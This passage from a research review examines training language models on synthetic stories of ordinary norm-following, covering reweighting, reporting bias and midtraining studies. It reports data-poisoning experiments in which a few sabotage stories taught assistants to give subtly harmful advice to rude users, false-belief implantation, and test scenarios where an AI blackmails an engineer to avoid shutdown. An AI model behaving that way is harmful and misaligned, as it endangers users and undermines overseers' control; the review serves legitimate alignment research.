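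A model may not learn in proportion to the shares the formula gives. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports experiments that trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies were a small enough share of the mixture, longer training barely helped the models memorise them. The training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster with the inverse of their share. Synthetic scenes could make up two thirds of all small requests and still be a minute share of the training text. But memorising somebody's birth date is different from picking up a tendency that thousands of scenes repeat, so the same threshold may not apply.

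### Reweighting existing text

A designer could also skip the generator and give each existing violation less weight. If every unmet request gets a weight of 1/*k*, 600 of them count as about 107. With 400 met requests at full weight, the unmet requests make up 21 percent of the weighted total.

To find *k*, the designer must count the violations in text, observe how often people break the norm, and divide one set of odds by the other. Mixing also requires the generator's violation rate, so reweighting has one fewer source of error. Reweighting also keeps the wording and circumstances of human writing. But the designer still has to find the violations, and a chapter of a novel may contain one refusal and dozens of instances of people following norms. Putting a low weight on the whole chapter would also give those instances less weight.

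Balancing many features at once is feasible in simpler data. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes reweighting SNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, to reduce the correlations between 3,866 features of the wording and the labels. Of 137 features used in the evaluation, all but two became better balanced or stayed about the same. Doing the same for conduct would require a separate *k* for each norm, and perhaps for each kind of person and place.

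If the text contains no example of a night-shift worker lending a colleague a charger, reweighting can't add one. Counting each met request 5.6 times also shows the model the same few scenes repeatedly, which may teach it their wording instead of the tendency to meet requests.

Generating missing material has a precedent in image captions, which also have a reporting bias. *Towards reporting bias in visual-language datasets* (2023) describes a method that creates new images and captions that describe objects and their attributes more fully. The method made models better at matching images with text and at handling combinations of objects and attributes. Those tests don't show whether it also improved the models' estimates of how often things occur.

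### The right total with the wrong details

A training text can have exactly 21 percent of small requests go unmet and still mislead a learner about who refuses whom. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all small requests go to friends, who fail to help 12 percent of the time, and half to strangers, who fail to help 30 percent of the time. Over-reporting failures by the same factor *k* raises these rates in text to 43 and 71 percent, and the overall rate is 60 percent as before.

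If the generator writes only about friends, adding the prescribed two synthetic scenes for every existing one, with a generator refusal rate of 2 percent, still lowers the overall refusal rate to 21 percent as planned. But the rate falls to 9 percent for friends and stays at 71 percent for strangers. A model that learned both rates would expect most strangers to refuse a small favour, although in reality most of them help.

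If the generator divided its scenes evenly, the rates would be 14 percent for friends and 28 percent for strangers, both close to the true rates. So even a crude generator that makes everyone equally helpful can do reasonably well if its scenes cover the right situations in the right proportions. A designer would have to check the rates within each group, because the total is the same in both cases.

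An experiment on another task shows that a model can learn a pattern like this from data with balanced totals. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, trained Llama 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every synthetic training set had equal numbers of the three possible answers. In one deliberately skewed version, the second sentence followed from the first exactly when all its words appeared in the first. Models trained on this version did increasingly badly on pairs such as "The doctor thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the doctor", which share their words although the second doesn't follow from the first, and their accuracy on such pairs fell towards zero. Unfiltered synthetic data didn't consistently cause this damage, which suggests that a generator's accidental patterns may be much milder than a deliberate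 one. They are still worth finding before training, because conditional behaviour can persist even when it seldom shows.

Rebalancing corrects the rate of refusals more easily than the reasons for them. In the worked example, about 94 percent of the unmet requests in the combined text still come from existing writing, because the generator contributes so few. Somebody found these worth describing, perhaps because they involved an old grudge or a cruel remark. Most real unmet requests presumably have duller causes, such as the other person not hearing or having their hands full. Adding compliance makes refusals a smaller share of the text but doesn't make them more ordinary, and neither does giving every refusal the same lower weight. A corpus meant to represent conduct accurately would therefore need some mundane violations as well as mundane compliance.

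### Synthetic scenes as a separate genre

The mixture formula averages human and synthetic scenes, but a model could instead learn that requests fail 60 percent of the time in human writing and 2 percent of the time in the generator's. If someone then gave it the start of a story in ordinary human prose, requests in its continuation would still fail 60 percent of the time.

Training rewards this separation. A language model receives a larger penalty, measured in bits, when it assigned a lower probability to the text that came next. If the model can't tell the sources apart, the lowest average penalty it can achieve is 0.74 bits for the outcome of each request, by predicting 21 percent everywhere. If it can tell them apart, the average falls to 0.41 bits. If the generator's rate were the true 21 percent and the synthetic share stayed the same, separating the sources would reduce the penalty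 by only about 0.11 bits instead of 0.33. Exaggerating good conduct in the synthetic text dilutes the skew quickly, but it also strengthens the incentive for the model to treat the synthetic scenes as a special case.

The sources are probably easy to tell apart. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the output of seven generators from human text almost perfectly. Paraphrasing the passages made it much harder to identify which model had written them, but not much harder to tell them from human text. The human passages came from a single collection about financial risk, so the result may not apply to stories.

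But recognising synthetic text doesn't stop a model from learning from it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents containing a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The original model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written. After training, it still used the claims in practical tasks and defended them against another model's arguments. Opening every document with a warning that it was synthetic and false made little difference, except for claims as outlandish as a new law of gravity.

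This is the best evidence that synthetic scenes would affect a learner's general expectations, but it concerns isolated facts. A learner that sees two baking temperatures has some reason to settle on one as the standard, whereas two refusal rates can both be correct for different kinds of text. Slocum and colleagues also found that when they trained the model on chats with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true, it stopped asserting them once the instruction was removed. They suggest that the model had learned to assert the claims as part of a role it was playing. Stories don't come with such an instruction, but a learner might still treat what happens in them as true only of fiction.

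Genre seems to matter when texts conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on invented biographies that gave different details in different styles. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novelistic one 63.9 percent of the time, even though both appeared equally often. It also came to favour named sources that agreed with most of the other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, marked reliable statements with one random string and unreliable statements with another. Their models then absorbed new statements with the reliable mark more fully. A corpus of compliance deliberately contradicts existing text, so a model might learn to discount it. But when Slocum and colleagues varied how credible the people and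 institutions in their documents looked, they found no strong effect. Any discount may be small compared with the effect of quantity.

Labelling the synthetic scenes would make them even easier to separate. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this kind of labelling to CTRL, a 2019 model. Each of CTRL's training documents began with a code for its source, and users could put these codes in a prompt to steer the model's writing. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model that saw each document's web address needed only 60 billion tokens (word fragments) of text to match one trained on 100 billion without it. Quality scores and topic labels gave no such benefit there, though *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports a similar reduction with finer-grained quality scores. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025)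 found a drawback in experiments with artificial languages, where models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden context of a short prompt.

Slocum and colleagues used a label for a different purpose, which was to stop their model from bringing up its new belief in answers to barely related questions. They put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document, did not train the model to predict the tag, and mixed in an equal amount of web text. The model then mentioned the claim much less often out of context but still largely believed it. This is useful for implanting a fact, such as one about cakes, but it could defeat the purpose for ordinary conduct, where the aim is to change what characters do when nobody has mentioned norms.

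Leaving the scenes unlabelled and spreading them through ordinary text seems safer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated text to synthetic documents weakened the traces that training on them left in a model's internal activity. A designer could test whether the model keeps the two sources apart by giving it two sets of unfinished request scenes, one written by people and one by the generator, matched for who is asking whom for what. Requests should be refused about equally often in both sets of continuations if the model has learned a single rate, but far more often after the human openings if it has kept the sources apart.

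## What training on stories about people does to a model

Training a model on thousands of scenes like Dana's trip to the pharmacy could change its predictions about people, its judgements or its own conduct. It might predict that more people will wait their turn. It might more readily call pushing in unacceptable. Or, when a user asks it to book a doctor's appointment, it might stop exaggerating the symptoms to get an earlier slot.

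Belief here means a view of what people usually do (the descriptive norm), and judgement means a view of what they should do (the injunctive norm). Conduct can depart from both, as when a shoplifter knows that most customers pay and may even agree that everyone should. The rebalancing argument is only that a model's beliefs will become more accurate. But most researchers who trained models on synthetic text in 2026 wanted better-behaved assistants, so they measured judgement or conduct, and their results are only indirect evidence about the argument.

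### A hundred bad stories among six thousand

*Story Imprinting* (2026) is the most detailed experiment with stories about people. It fine-tuned (further trained) two aligned models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on stories in which one character asks for help and another gives it.

Kimi-K2 wrote each story in two steps. First it wrote a dialogue of about ten exchanges on one of 140 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or organising an event. Then it turned the dialogue into prose, keeping every exchange and adding narration that didn't comment on the characters' actions or describe their thoughts. In the benign stories, the person asking stays polite and the helper gives good advice throughout. In the sabotage stories, the person asking bursts into insults at a random point, and from then on the helper gives subtly harmful advice while staying calm and friendly.

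Each training set had 6,000 stories, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 showed sabotage. Every story became a training example in which a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it.

The test used conversations, not stories. In each one, another model posed as a user who wanted advice in one of twelve situations absent from the training set, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. In half of the conversations, this model insulted the assistant partway through. A judge model then decided whether the assistant had given harmful advice.

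| Training | Harmful advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 | Harmful advice after an insult, Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 6,000 benign stories | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 5,900 benign stories and 100 sabotage stories | 16% | 18.6% |

With 2,000 sabotage stories, the figure for Kimi-K2.6 rose to 59.9 percent. The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories never gave harmful advice when users stayed polite. The stories, which were about human characters, had therefore taught an AI assistant both how and when to misbehave in ordinary conversation.

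In some of that 16 percent, the assistant may only have been giving in to an unhappy user when it took back safe advice after an insult. To rule this out, the researchers wrote fixed conversations in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. The user then asked the assistant to choose between two options, such as stirring banana or honey into the oatmeal of an eight-month-old, for whom honey is dangerous. On this test, GPT-4.1 stayed near zero after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it recommended the unsafe option to rude users 8 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. Kimi-K2.6 did so 3 to 22 percent of the time after only 100. The effect is therefore hard to dispute after 2,000 stories, but after 100 it depends on the model and the test.

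### Why 5,900 good stories didn't help

Nobody insults the helper in any of the benign stories, so the only examples of what a helper does after an insult are the stories in which it turns harmful. The rate of sabotage was 1.7 percent over the whole training set but 100 percent after an insult. A model that learned the second figure would behave much as these models began to, so the result need not mean that good examples are weak and bad ones strong. This is an extreme case of a corpus in which bad behavior is acceptably rare overall but far too common in one situation.

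The obvious remedy is to add stories in which the helper is insulted and keeps giving good advice. The experiment included no such stories, so it can't show how many would be enough.

Stories about calm mornings at the pharmacy, however many, may teach a model nothing about how people behave when the last train is cancelled. But scenes of good conduct under provocation fit awkwardly in a corpus of *mundane* norm-following, because someone who answers abuse politely will often tell a friend about it later, and then the scene no longer counts as mundane. Staff at a complaints desk might be an exception, since they put up with rudeness all day.

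The row for benign stories alone is this experiment's closest test of routine good conduct, and it shows no benefit. GPT-4.1 had almost no room to improve, since its starting rate of 0.3 percent is about two of 720 conversations. Kimi-K2.6 had slightly more room but got worse. In the fixed conversations, the version trained on benign stories recommended a risky painkiller to rude users 12.6 percent of the time, compared with nearly zero for the original model. The trained version often named the safe drug first and then allowed a small dose of the risky one. Fine-tuning on stories of any kind may have made the model a little less careful, but this was the worst of four scenarios, and the result could also be specific to it.

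### What a model picks up from narration

Training on stories in which people follow norms incidentally works only if the model picks up details that the narrator never points out. Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* gives some reason to think a model would.

In these stories, the helpers gave competent advice about either spreadsheets or emotional troubles such as grief, and never said which they preferred. The sets of stories differed only in their narration. In one set of 4,000, a helper's fingers found the keyboard at once when the subject was spreadsheets. In another, they paused as though the air had thickened. Two judge models removed every story in which they found the narrator stating the preference outright. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 which of two tasks it would rather do.

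| Training | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose a logic task over recommending comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

So a model can absorb a disposition that no sentence states, if thousands of stories hint at it, and can apply it to tasks the stories never mention. This is encouraging for scenes like the second version of Dana's errand. But the hints about spreadsheets were probably much stronger than a few words about the back of a line, because the generator had instructions to fill the narration with them. The test also measured a stated preference, which is closer to conduct than to a belief about people.

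When the researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1, the neutral stories, which gave no hint of a preference, also moved the model substantially away from spreadsheets. Anyone whose only baseline is the model without training could easily credit a corpus about compliance with a change that any set of stories would have caused.

### The assistant takes after characters like itself

The same researchers wanted to know which characters an assistant learns from. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories, half with a polite, helpful character and half with a contrasting one, such as a dismissive character. When someone tells them not to do something, one type starts talking about bees and the other about crows. An assistant has no other reason to bring up either, so if it mentions one in later conversations, that shows which character the assistant learned it from. A second training set swapped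 the two, in case bees are easier to learn.

When users told the trained assistant not to do something, it mentioned the helpful character's animal in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. The gap was smallest when the other character was a polite person asking for help (about 30 percent versus 20). The assistant takes most from the characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the *affinity effect*.

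Some of the resemblances are surprising. In one experiment on GPT-4.1, the two sets of helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. The assistant picked up the habit of helpers from universities like Yale and Cambridge 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for helpers from universities like Wichita State. Being an AI seems to matter less. In preliminary runs, stories about AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people.

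When the researchers instructed the same model to be dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive character's animal instead. The model had learned the habits of both kinds of people, but the default assistant mainly followed one of them. This is good evidence that a model's picture of people can change separately from its own conduct, if that picture includes any pattern the model can reproduce on request.

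The affinity effect also means that a corpus meant to shape a model's beliefs would differ from one meant to shape its conduct. The mixture formula counts every scene equally, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate picture of people. A corpus meant to influence an assistant's conduct should have the norms kept by characters who resemble the assistant. In Dana's story, that character is the pharmacist, who barely appears.

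It may also limit the harm from reporting bias. A man who pushes into a queue and starts an argument is nothing like a helpful assistant, so a model could badly overestimate how common such men are without becoming more like them. The researchers worry more about polite, knowledgeable advisers with a bad habit, who are common in fiction, such as the crooked family lawyer or the doctor with a secret.

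It is uncertain how much of this survives in real training. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chat data. But when they trained a base model on stories mixed with text resembling pretraining data, the transfer was much weaker. A rebalancing corpus would be a small part of a similar mixture.

Characters can also shift a model's judgement. In another set of stories, one character argues either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. After training on stories in which the characters from elite universities argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers to 54.8 percent of open questions. That fell to 21.1 percent when those characters argued for people alive today. When universities were assigned at random, it was 27.5 percent, close to the original model's 25.2 percent.

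A second measure asked the model to choose between fictional charities. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16.3 percent of the time, and the version trained with universities assigned at random chose it 69.2 percent of the time. Training on text about the debate changed the model's choices more than any difference in who argued for what. A corpus about queues and borrowed chargers might have similar side effects, which its builder would not find by counting violations.

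### Stories about well-behaved machines

Most other studies of how synthetic text affects a model's conduct use text about AI systems. Tice and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the acceptable option, and the text explains why it avoided the alternative. The documents imitate formats such as news articles, textbook chapters, research papers and film summaries.

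In the test, a prompt told the model that it was an AI and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. The model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time without the synthetic documents and 9 percent with them. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent. Documents about badly behaved AIs had a much smaller effect, raising the rate from 45 to 51 percent. The benefit of the good examples persisted after further training into a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with those examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for models trained without them.

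A base model answers such a question by predicting what an AI would do. It applies what it has learned about AIs to itself, so its beliefs about AIs and its own conduct are almost the same thing in this test. Text about people doesn't provide this direct link. A model that learns that nearly everyone waits their turn learns what an AI does only insofar as an AI resembles the people who wait.

Tice and colleagues also trained models on two collections of fiction, and both did far worse than the documents in the main experiment. One consisted of 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other had 28,872 new stories about a virtuous entity identified by a special marker instead of a name. When prompted to act as that entity, the model trained on the second collection scored better than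 the model trained on unfiltered web text. But the story-trained models had also learned from text with most discussion of AI removed, and that alone lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent, so the stories may have contributed little to the improvement.

The rewritten classics came to about 880 million tokens, against roughly 500 million for the main documents at the same stage of training, so quantity wasn't the problem. But they averaged nearly 170,000 tokens each, the length of a novel, and the AI was often a minor character. Tice and colleagues suggest that plot and scenery took up most of the text. They also point out that the main documents closely resembled the test questions, and that a small model may be unable to generalize from a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about deceiving its developers.

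Anthropic had more success with fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude in invented scenarios, including one where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) significantly reduced misconduct. In another experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to other synthetic documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users.

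Fiction can therefore improve a model's conduct, at least when it is about AIs. Anthropic's stories were short, around 2,500 tokens each, and its models were far more capable. The stories also described at length how the AI reached its decisions and handled its feelings. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that these descriptions matter, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

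If showing a character's reasoning does matter, that is a problem for stories of mundane compliance, because Dana doesn't deliberate about joining a queue. Some evidence suggests that it matters. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on chat transcripts in which the assistant merely avoided misconduct, the model's misconduct rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons. But the sabotage stories described nobody's thoughts, and the habit still transferred. Perhaps a model can copy a specific habit from actions alone but needs reasons to improve more generally.

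### When good and bad examples have the same effect

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI reused some of these documents to train a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

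On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences between them. But in most of the conversational tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples had similar results, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average. The documents included science fiction and film summaries, but OpenAI did not test fiction separately.

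OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. The same could happen with ordinary norms. If a corpus about people waiting in queues improved a model, the benefit might come from the topic of queues rather than the good behaviour shown. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with a corpus containing equally many scenes of people pushing in.

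### Whether the change lasts

The effects of a compliance corpus may not survive later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic reports meant to encourage compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

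Their reports presented animal welfare as something competent institutions consider as a matter of course, without telling the reader to care about animals. That is close to describing a norm as routine, and training on the reports changed the model's judgement. But they also claimed that AI systems naturally develop empathy and credited compassion with better results, so the routine tone may have contributed little to that change.

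Adding the text earlier might help. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10 percent of a 3-billion-parameter model's training documents. Models trained on the reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, but models trained on them only near the end did not. The early group's advantage in these dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model with less training and 19 for the larger one. The reflections had no characters or plot, and they contained judgements of the surrounding text, which incidental compliance avoids. The study therefore offers some evidence about when to add value-laden text but little about stories.

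The evidence on when to add the documents conflicts. Tice and colleagues got their lowest rate of misaligned choices in a base model by adding them only in the last 1 percent of training. Once the models had become chat assistants, adding them throughout training gave a slightly lower rate than adding them only at the end, 13.2 percent compared with 15.2 percent.

A corpus's effect may also depend on the training that follows it. Minder and colleagues found that the benefits shrank when the later chat training didn't match the voice of the reflections. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical later training ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Adding reminders of the character in the corpus to later training may not be enough. One experiment in *Stress-testing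 Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this by adding phrases to the later training examples. The phrases cast the assistant as the AI dispatcher it was meant to resemble, but they had no strong effect.

### Nobody has tested routine human compliance

The closest study of beliefs about people is *Social Priors* (2026), which trained models on synthetic documents describing the people who use AI. The documents affected how much the models trusted those people and cooperated with them. Here a belief about people changes a model's behavior through trust rather than imitation. Synthetic text about ordinary norm-following could have a similar effect. A model that expects most people to keep their word might check less often whether they have. This would suit most users, but it would also help the occasional fraudster.

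Changing a model's beliefs doesn't always change its behaviour, however. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this training would keep the model from misbehaving more widely if it later learned to reward hack, but the training did not prevent that.

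| Study | Whose conduct the synthetic text describes | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Story Imprinting | people giving advice | conduct, stated preferences and moral judgement |
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems | choices made as an AI |
| Kutasov and colleagues | AI systems | mainly conduct in invented predicaments |
| OpenAI | AI systems | choices made as an AI, and conduct |
| Minder and colleagues | nobody in particular | judgement, and resistance to harmful requests |
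| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | institutions and AI systems | moral judgement |
| Social Priors | people who use AI | trust and cooperation |

None of these studies tested the effect of training on text about people routinely following everyday norms, and no other study appears to have done so. None of them measured whether a model's estimate of how often people break a norm became more accurate.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap with the methods in *Story Imprinting*. It would need a norm with an observed violation rate and a model that gets that rate clearly wrong, so there is an error to correct. Researchers could train one group of models on scenes in which people keep the norm, a second on the same scenes with the norm broken, and a third on stories in which the norm never comes up. They could then ask each model how often people break the norm and whether breaking it is acceptable,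 count the violations in stories it writes, and give it a task in which it could break the norm itself.

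## Typical or ideal: what a model writes when asked for normal behaviour

The obvious way for a dataset builder to get scenes of ordinary conduct is to ask a model for people behaving normally. But people use "normal" to mean something closer to what they approve of than the average is, and a model that learned the word from their writing may use it the same way. Its scenes would then show people behaving somewhat better than they actually do.

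### "Normal" is usually better than average

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities. About a third guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal.

| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television watched in a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
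| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

People apparently think that the average person watches more television than is normal and tells nearly three times the normal number of lies. The amount people considered normal fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities that Bear and Knobe studied. The six exceptions included doctors' lateness and cheating on taxes. Three of the six were exceptions again when Bear and Knobe repeated the study with more people, so something besides the average and the ideal must also affect what seems normal. Bear and Knobe had chosen quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. The averages are participants' guesses, so they don't show how often people actually lie.

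The pattern also appears without the word "normal". In another study, 101 people rated various amounts as large or small. They began to count television-watching as a lot at 3.83 hours, slightly under the guessed average, so the pull toward the ideal was much weaker here. In a third study, 542 people rated short descriptions of such things as teachers, dogs and holidays. The grandmother they considered most average loves her grandchildren but is occasionally grumpy and prefers to be alone. They rated her as less prototypical than a sweeter grandmother who tells stories and knits.

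The last study tested cause and effect with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Participants saw 100 stagnars of different lengths, each shown for a second with a grade for how well it worked. Bear and Knobe varied which lengths were common and which earned an A. When 302 participants adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one, the grades pulled the normal length towards the ideal but had no such effect on the average length. So the participants had not simply misremembered what they saw.

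### Measuring the pull in a language model

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, put similar questions to GPT-4. In separate conversations they asked for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind, which they call a sample. They then calculated how far the sample had moved from the average towards the ideal, as a share of the gap between them:

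shift = (average − sample) / (average − ideal).

A shift of 0 means that the sample equals the average, and a shift of 1 means that it equals the ideal. The shift is negative if the sample moves away from the ideal and greater than 1 if it goes past the ideal. In one example, GPT-4 estimated average television-watching at 3.5 hours a day and the ideal at 2, and gave 2.5 as its sample. The shift is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The human answers about normal viewing give a similar shift of 0.97 / 1.66, or about 0.58.

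The example is uncertain because a results table from the same run lists the sample as 3.5, which would make the shift zero. That run had the randomness in GPT-4's answers turned off. With some randomness, the mean answers were 3.36 for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the sample, a shift of only 0.07.

### Three hours, three dollars, three calories

GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side of its average for 24 of 36 quantities. Sivaprasad and colleagues concluded that the model is biased toward the ideal, but the samples suggest a simpler explanation. The last column of the table below comes from an earlier study in which people gave the first number that came to mind.

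| | GPT-4's average | GPT-4's ideal | GPT-4's sample | People's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories eaten in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 1,859 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 508 | 0 | 2.88 | 350 |
| Times swearing in a day | 80 | 0 | 2.97 | 11.26 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 7.32 |
| Computer crashes in a week | 0.55 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.14 |

GPT-4 seems to have taken the phrase "the first number that comes to mind" literally. Of the 36 samples, 25 were between 2 and 4 whatever the unit, including 3.7 calories a day, which is nobody's ideal. With randomness turned off and 40 quantities, 30 of the samples were exactly 3.

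GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the 36 quantities, so a tendency to give small numbers can easily look like a pull towards the ideal. A program that always answered 3 would have been on the ideal side of the average 26 times, two more than GPT-4. The informative cases are those where the two tendencies would move the sample in different directions. GPT-4's ideals for sleep, exercise and eating fruit and vegetables were higher than its averages, yet its samples for all three were far below those averages. When its average was under 3, as with computer crashes, its sample was always higher than the average, even if the ideal was zero. The 2024 results for real quantities are therefore almost no evidence of a pull towards the ideal.

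Sivaprasad and colleagues also found no correlation between GPT-4's shifts and people's, and took this as a sign that the model's values differ from ours. The same result could occur if GPT-4 has a habit of answering "three".

Their longer version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), fixes only part of this. It covers 500 quantities in ten areas of life and rewords the request for a sample. GPT-4's sample was on the ideal side for 304 of the 444 quantities counted, or 68 percent, almost the same share as before. The new list includes many things that people want more of, such as planting trees and composting household waste, and for those a tendency to give small numbers would move the samples away from the ideal. But the paper doesn't print the new samples, so readers can't check whether GPT-4 still has that tendency. Its appendix also reprints the old samples, including the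 3.7 calories, as supporting evidence.

### Better evidence from an invented hobby

Another experiment by the same team avoids the difficulty. They told GPT-4 about a hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spend on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, with a grade beside each number. In one version, doctors recommend glubbing and higher numbers get better grades. In another, doctors warn against too much of it and lower numbers get better grades. The team then asked GPT-4 for the first number of glubbing hours that came to mind.

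Over 100 runs, the samples averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was healthier, 36.5 when less was, and close to 45 in a control version that favoured neither direction. When asked for the average instead, GPT-4 answered about 45 in every version, so it had read the data correctly. Random grades had no significant effect. A bias toward small numbers can't explain the results, because the shift persisted when the researchers raised the mean to 445. The samples then averaged 489 when more was better and 442 when less was.

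The pull toward the ideal remained when the prompt asked for a number that follows the distribution, with samples of about 48 and 43 hours. When less glubbing was healthier and the prompt explicitly warned GPT-4 not to go lower than was likely, its samples still averaged 40 hours. These results count against the objection that the pull appears only because a prompt full of medical advice invites a recommendation.

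A medical case study found a similar shift toward the ideal. GPT-4 estimated recovery times from lists of symptoms, and here its samples were at least plausible. Out of 33 lists, the sample was on the ideal side of the average for 24, equal to the average for six and on the opposite side for three. Many of the shifts were small, but a habit of giving low numbers can't explain them, because in all four lists where the ideal was longer than the average, the sample was longer too.

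The results about typical characters may be the most relevant to a story generator, since stories need teachers and shopkeepers more often than numbers. GPT-4 rated Bear and Knobe's descriptions from 0 to 7. A young teacher who captivates her students and gets them into good colleges scored 1 for being average but 6.5 for being prototypical. A teacher who basically knows her subject but is uninspiring and not fond of her job scored 4.5 for both. Of the 46 descriptions, 39 showed a shift towards the ideal. If GPT-4 chose characters by how prototypical they seemed, it would favour inspiring teachers.

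### Larger models and more preference training

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), the team's own summary of the project, reports that the pull towards the ideal appears across 15 models, not just GPT-4, and increases with model size and with training on instructions and human preferences. If so, the models a builder would most like to use to generate text are also the most likely to idealise. The glubbing results vary, though. Llama 3 70B behaved much like GPT-4. Samples from Mixtral, made by the French company Mistral, moved strongly upwards when more glubbing was healthier, but when less was healthier they averaged 46.9, slightly above the model's stated average of 45.2. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026.

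The summary leaves open how much of the pull comes from the original training text and how much from later preference training. This matters when choosing a generator, because a base model would avoid only the part that preference training adds.

It also advises anyone who needs realistic samples to add a separate step to correct or reweight them. Having a model do the correcting is risky. Sivaprasad and colleagues asked a model to judge how likely each sample was to belong to the list of glubbing hours. When less glubbing was healthier, the model rated low numbers as more likely (a correlation of −0.65), and when more was healthier, it leaned slightly towards high ones (0.22). A critic that wasn't given the health advice did better. A model that screens scenes for realism might similarly discard ordinary lapses and keep good behaviour.

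### Knowing a rate without reproducing it

A generator could depict good conduct too often even if it doesn't favour the ideal. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can describe a distribution of answers but can't reproduce it when asked for one answer at a time. The paper traces this failure to the probabilities the models assign to possible answers, and links it to instruction training.

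Suppose a generator correctly estimates that 21 percent of small requests go unmet. If a builder asks it for a thousand separate scenes of such requests, it might have the other person help in every one, because helping is the likelier outcome each time. The corpus would look idealised even though each scene was the generator's best guess.

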